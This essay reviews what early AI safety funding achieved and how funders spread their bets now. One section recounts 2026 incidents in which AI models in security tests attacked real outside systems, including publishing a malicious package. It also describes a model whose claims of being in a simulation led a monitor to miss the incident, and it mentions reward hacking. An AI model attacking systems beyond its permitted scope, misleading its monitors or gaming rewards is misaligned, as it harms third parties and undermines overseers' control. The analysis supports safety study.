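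Mengesha wants much more preparation for failure but still thinks prevention has the highest expected value against existential risk. As with Wildavsky's argument, general preparation is worth more if small failures are likely to come first, while specific technical work is worth more if the first serious loss of control could be too large to recover from.

Some technical work is useful even when a company doesn't know which threat it will face. A company that can monitor its AI agents and stop them quickly is better protected against an agent that a criminal has hijacked, one that has misunderstood its instructions, and one that is deliberately evading control. The last is the most likely to defeat the monitoring.

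## What early AI safety funding has produced

Funders began paying for some AI safety research years before today's language models existed, so its record gives some idea of whether such work carries over to AI systems that nobody had in mind. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the easiest funder to follow because it published its reasons for funding this work at the time.

### What Open Philanthropy expected

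In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He based the estimate mainly on long discussions with three young researchers who were also friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He gave less weight to surveys of experts because most respondents seemed to answer off the cuff.

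The same month, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the subject would become a priority. Misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe, and few people were working to prevent one. He had once assumed that AI methods would change too much for early technical work to be relevant, but now thought some problems were worth studying straight away. Because the timing and form of advanced AI were uncertain, he preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios. A main aim was to get more technically trained people thinking about the risks, even if their first projects led nowhere.

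Karnofsky also listed ways this could go wrong. His advisers might be an echo chamber, AI companies might do the same research without his help, and publicity about the dangers might lead to premature regulation.

The first grants totalled about $7.5 million by October 2016, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of this, $5.5 million went to a new research centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

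Open Philanthropy (2017) mainly wanted influence over OpenAI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading developer would be useful in more futures than any single line of research. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties gave outsiders a reason to want an independent review of the grant, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

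### What it got right and wrong

Karnofsky's forecast runs until 2036, so nobody can score it yet. Open Philanthropy chose its organisations well. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two developers most worth being close to, and both are still among the leaders.

It was less successful at predicting how AI would develop. Karnofsky gave unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, as an example of a problem that might be hard enough to slow progress dramatically. But developers made much of their later progress by training models to predict the next word in enormous amounts of unlabelled text.

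Karnofsky described in most detail the danger of an AI that learns by trial and error to earn a high score, then takes control of the scoring system. No leading AI has done this on the scale he feared, but a milder version called reward hacking, in which models find ways to earn a reward in training without doing the task, is now a routine problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review that spring flagged more than 10 per cent of the company's training environments for faults that included reward hacking.

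In its published case for the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy allowed for future disagreements with OpenAI's leaders. It didn't discuss what would happen if OpenAI, then a non-profit, became a profit-making business. OpenAI has since done so, which changed its leaders' incentives.

### Three lines of research

Early researchers disagreed about what to study. Those at MIRI worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, hoping to understand how a perfectly rational machine would reason before anyone built a powerful one. Their best-known result, logical induction, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. For example, someone without time to calculate the trillionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a 10 per cent chance.

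Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its approach. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains why the funder gave another $3.75 million in October 2017. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, but thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable because it was so different from everything else. Two more general-support grants brought the total to about $14.6 million by 2020.

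So far little of this work has carried over to language models, because developers train a model and then try to find out what it has learned, rather than writing down how it should reason. In 2020 MIRI announced that a newer research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its main work. This doesn't prove that the grants were unwise, since a funder who backs several long shots should expect most of them to fail.

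Learning from human feedback carried over much better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which behaviour was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, a separate program that scores each clip. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so scores of 2 and 1 give a 73 per cent chance. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores, and learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

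Researchers could use almost the same method on language models by asking people to compare pieces of text. OpenAI had done so by 2019, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. In 2017, Olah and colleagues at Google published methods for generating images that produce the strongest response in a chosen part of an image-recognition network. Researchers now search language models for internal patterns that represent particular ideas, but the image-generation methods were of little use for text.

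| Line of work | First tried on | What carried over to language models | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised agents | Mathematical models of reasoning | Little so far | Most of the formal results |
| Human feedback | Simulated robots and Atari games | The training method | Planned extensions, until models were far larger |
| Interpretability | Image-recognition networks | The aim and general approach | Tools that relied on pictures |

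Work on real networks carried over better than work on ideal ones, probably because language models are also trained networks. If AI had taken another route, such as programs that reason by explicit rules, the order might have been different. The comparison also shows only whether developers use the work, not whether it has made AI safer.

### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He never thought it would be enough by itself, because people can reward behaviour that looks good but isn't. But he argues that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts.

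Critics reply that human feedback made AI more profitable and so brought the dangers closer. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka argued that human feedback was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought ChatGPT's effect on AI research was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment.

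Christiano answered that a model trained with human feedback was only modestly better than its predecessor, which had learned by imitating good answers. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not realised how good language models had become. He also thought somebody else would soon have developed training with human feedback, and gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so he was a poor example of what people outside the field would have done.

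Christiano's and Habryka's estimates were closer than their arguments suggest. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, so human feedback would account for at least four to eight weeks of his estimate. Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and language models had saved AI developers only a few days.

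Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so aggressively towards users in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. He took this as evidence that training with human feedback was essential to a successful product, though he relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had not used it. If the guess was right, the example supports both sides, because the training that made chatbots less aggressive made them both safer, in an everyday sense, and easier to sell.

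It seems clear that human feedback led to both lost time and progress in safety research. It is harder to tell whether losing a few weeks did more harm than the research did good, and neither Christiano nor Habryka quantified the research's benefit. Christiano did concede one strong argument for having waited. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and returned to these methods later.

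The people behind the early projects contributed to later work at least as much as the projects themselves. Amodei and Olah helped to found Anthropic, and the independent evaluator METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano started after leaving OpenAI. Karnofsky had hoped for this when he put people ahead of particular projects, but it also had a downside. Christiano thinks the best argument that the field did harm is that people who cared about safety helped to train language models, regardless of their work on human feedback.

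### When safety tests reached the real internet

In 2026 AI companies discovered that some of their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four such incidents involving its Claude models. Each model had to find hidden information by attacking computers in a simulated network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected, and they attacked real targets. One published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

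Karnofsky's 2016 list of dangers covered the general problem, including AI systems that fail to notice a major change in their circumstances and harmful behaviour that appears in complicated real situations but not in testing. But Anthropic had not foreseen how the problem would arise. It had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within its limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

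The harm also came from testing meant to prepare for future threats. Companies remove the usual safeguards in these tests to measure what a model can do. That is reasonable if the test environment is sealed, but Anthropic had relied largely on that seal for protection.

A few months earlier, in April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide programme to protect its models from thieves and its own systems from AI agents, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The programme overlooked tests that outside partners ran. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have taken far less effort than the programme and would probably have prevented all four incidents.

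Some existing arrangements did help, though mostly after the damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records of 141,006 test runs, and it found the incidents the next day. The two victims it was initially able to reach had not noticed anything. The public software repository's automatic defences, which work against both human and AI attackers, had removed the malicious package within an hour.

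Stored records are useful whatever goes wrong, but someone has to know what to look for. The first search missed a January incident, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
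|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter for risky autonomous actions | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |

The monitor missed the most worrying incident, which involved Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the model's written reasoning, the share of actions that the monitor flagged rose from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. But with the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. A company would therefore do better to run two monitors, one that is given the reasoning and one that isn't.

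Anthropic's investigators made the same mistake at first. In July they reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. They withdrew this in September, after re-running Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability, after nearly a decade of research, gave only weak support to the conclusion investigators had reached by other means, and couldn't settle what the model believed.

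Anthropic had already built training exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task is impossible, but it removed them from the final version of Mythos 5 because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Its safety tests showed only a slight decline without the exercises, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained with more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

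All this is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in showing that the problem is under control. METR agreed to investigate separately, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

### How funders spread their bets now

Far more money is now available than in 2016. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants, gives these rough figures for the largest funders:

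| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

If the forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving will provide about 55 per cent of the money from funders listed in the guide, down from about 70 per cent. The funders also favour different work. Macroscopic funds research on AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, while Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants off-switches and legal limits on AI as well as constructive uses of it. But their funding decisions are less independent than they appear from the list, because several funders contribute to the same smaller funds.

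Some grants could do harm if the funder has misjudged the situation. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was often unsure whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad in the long run. It therefore gave many such goals low priority and funded research on which ones were worth pursuing.

The OpenAI Foundation announced a different approach in June 2026. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological security, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and research on how AI affects young people. Much of the biological work is general preparation, such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment.

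Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. He now sees that as only one part of the task. His model is the way societies learned to live with fire and electricity, through building codes, fire brigades, circuit breakers and independent testing. That history supports having many layers of defence, but it gives little reason to expect them to be ready in time, because cities developed most of these protections after fires and electrocutions had shown what was needed. Zaremba acknowledges that AI is moving much faster.

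The foundation also has an unusual conflict of interest. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, Zaremba co-founded the company, and the foundation and OpenAI share a governance structure, as Almeida (2026) points out. The foundation has more to give away when OpenAI prospers, but some of the research it pays for could show that OpenAI's products are unsafe. It could reduce this conflict by letting outsiders choose the grants on model safety and by promising not to review results before publication.

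### Why nobody knows what the early money achieved

Funders mostly judge their record by examples. In *Regranting in 2026*, the funding platform Manifund describes a $143,000 grant that helped to start a research group in 2023. The group later merged with another and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few successes like this can prove the value of its programme, even if many other grants fail. Big successes could make up for many failures, but a larger grant shows that another funder was impressed, not that the research reduced any danger. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive admits to having struggled for years to describe its track record crisply.

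The OpenAI grant shows why it is difficult to judge what early funding produced. Open Philanthropy followed good practice by writing down its review questions in advance, including whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but it didn't say what answer would count as failure. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but adds that any board member's effect is hard to establish. OpenAI's other backers had pledged $1 billion, so the company would probably have survived without the grant. It might also have developed human feedback methods without it.

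No one can observe what would have happened without the early funding. There is also no unaffected group of researchers to compare with those who were funded, because the field was small and its members advised one another, changed employers and published their methods. Rejected applicants are a poor comparison because funders thought their projects were worse.

Funders could still keep records that allow a partial comparison. Before each grant, they could write down how likely they think the work is to succeed, which threat it is meant to address, and what the applicant would do without the money. Five or ten years later, someone outside the organisation could check who had used the results and whether they had used them against a different threat, which would give a rough measure of transfer. Funders would have to track failures as carefully as successes and publish both.

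Funders could also choose by lottery among applications they consider about equally good. If 40 per cent of the winners produced something AI developers use, compared with 30 per cent of the losers, the grants would account for the difference of 10 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 350 applicants in each group. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, and most were probably not borderline cases, so several funders would have to combine their results over some years. They would also learn little from a lottery about the rare grant that succeeds spectacularly, which is the kind they most hope to make.
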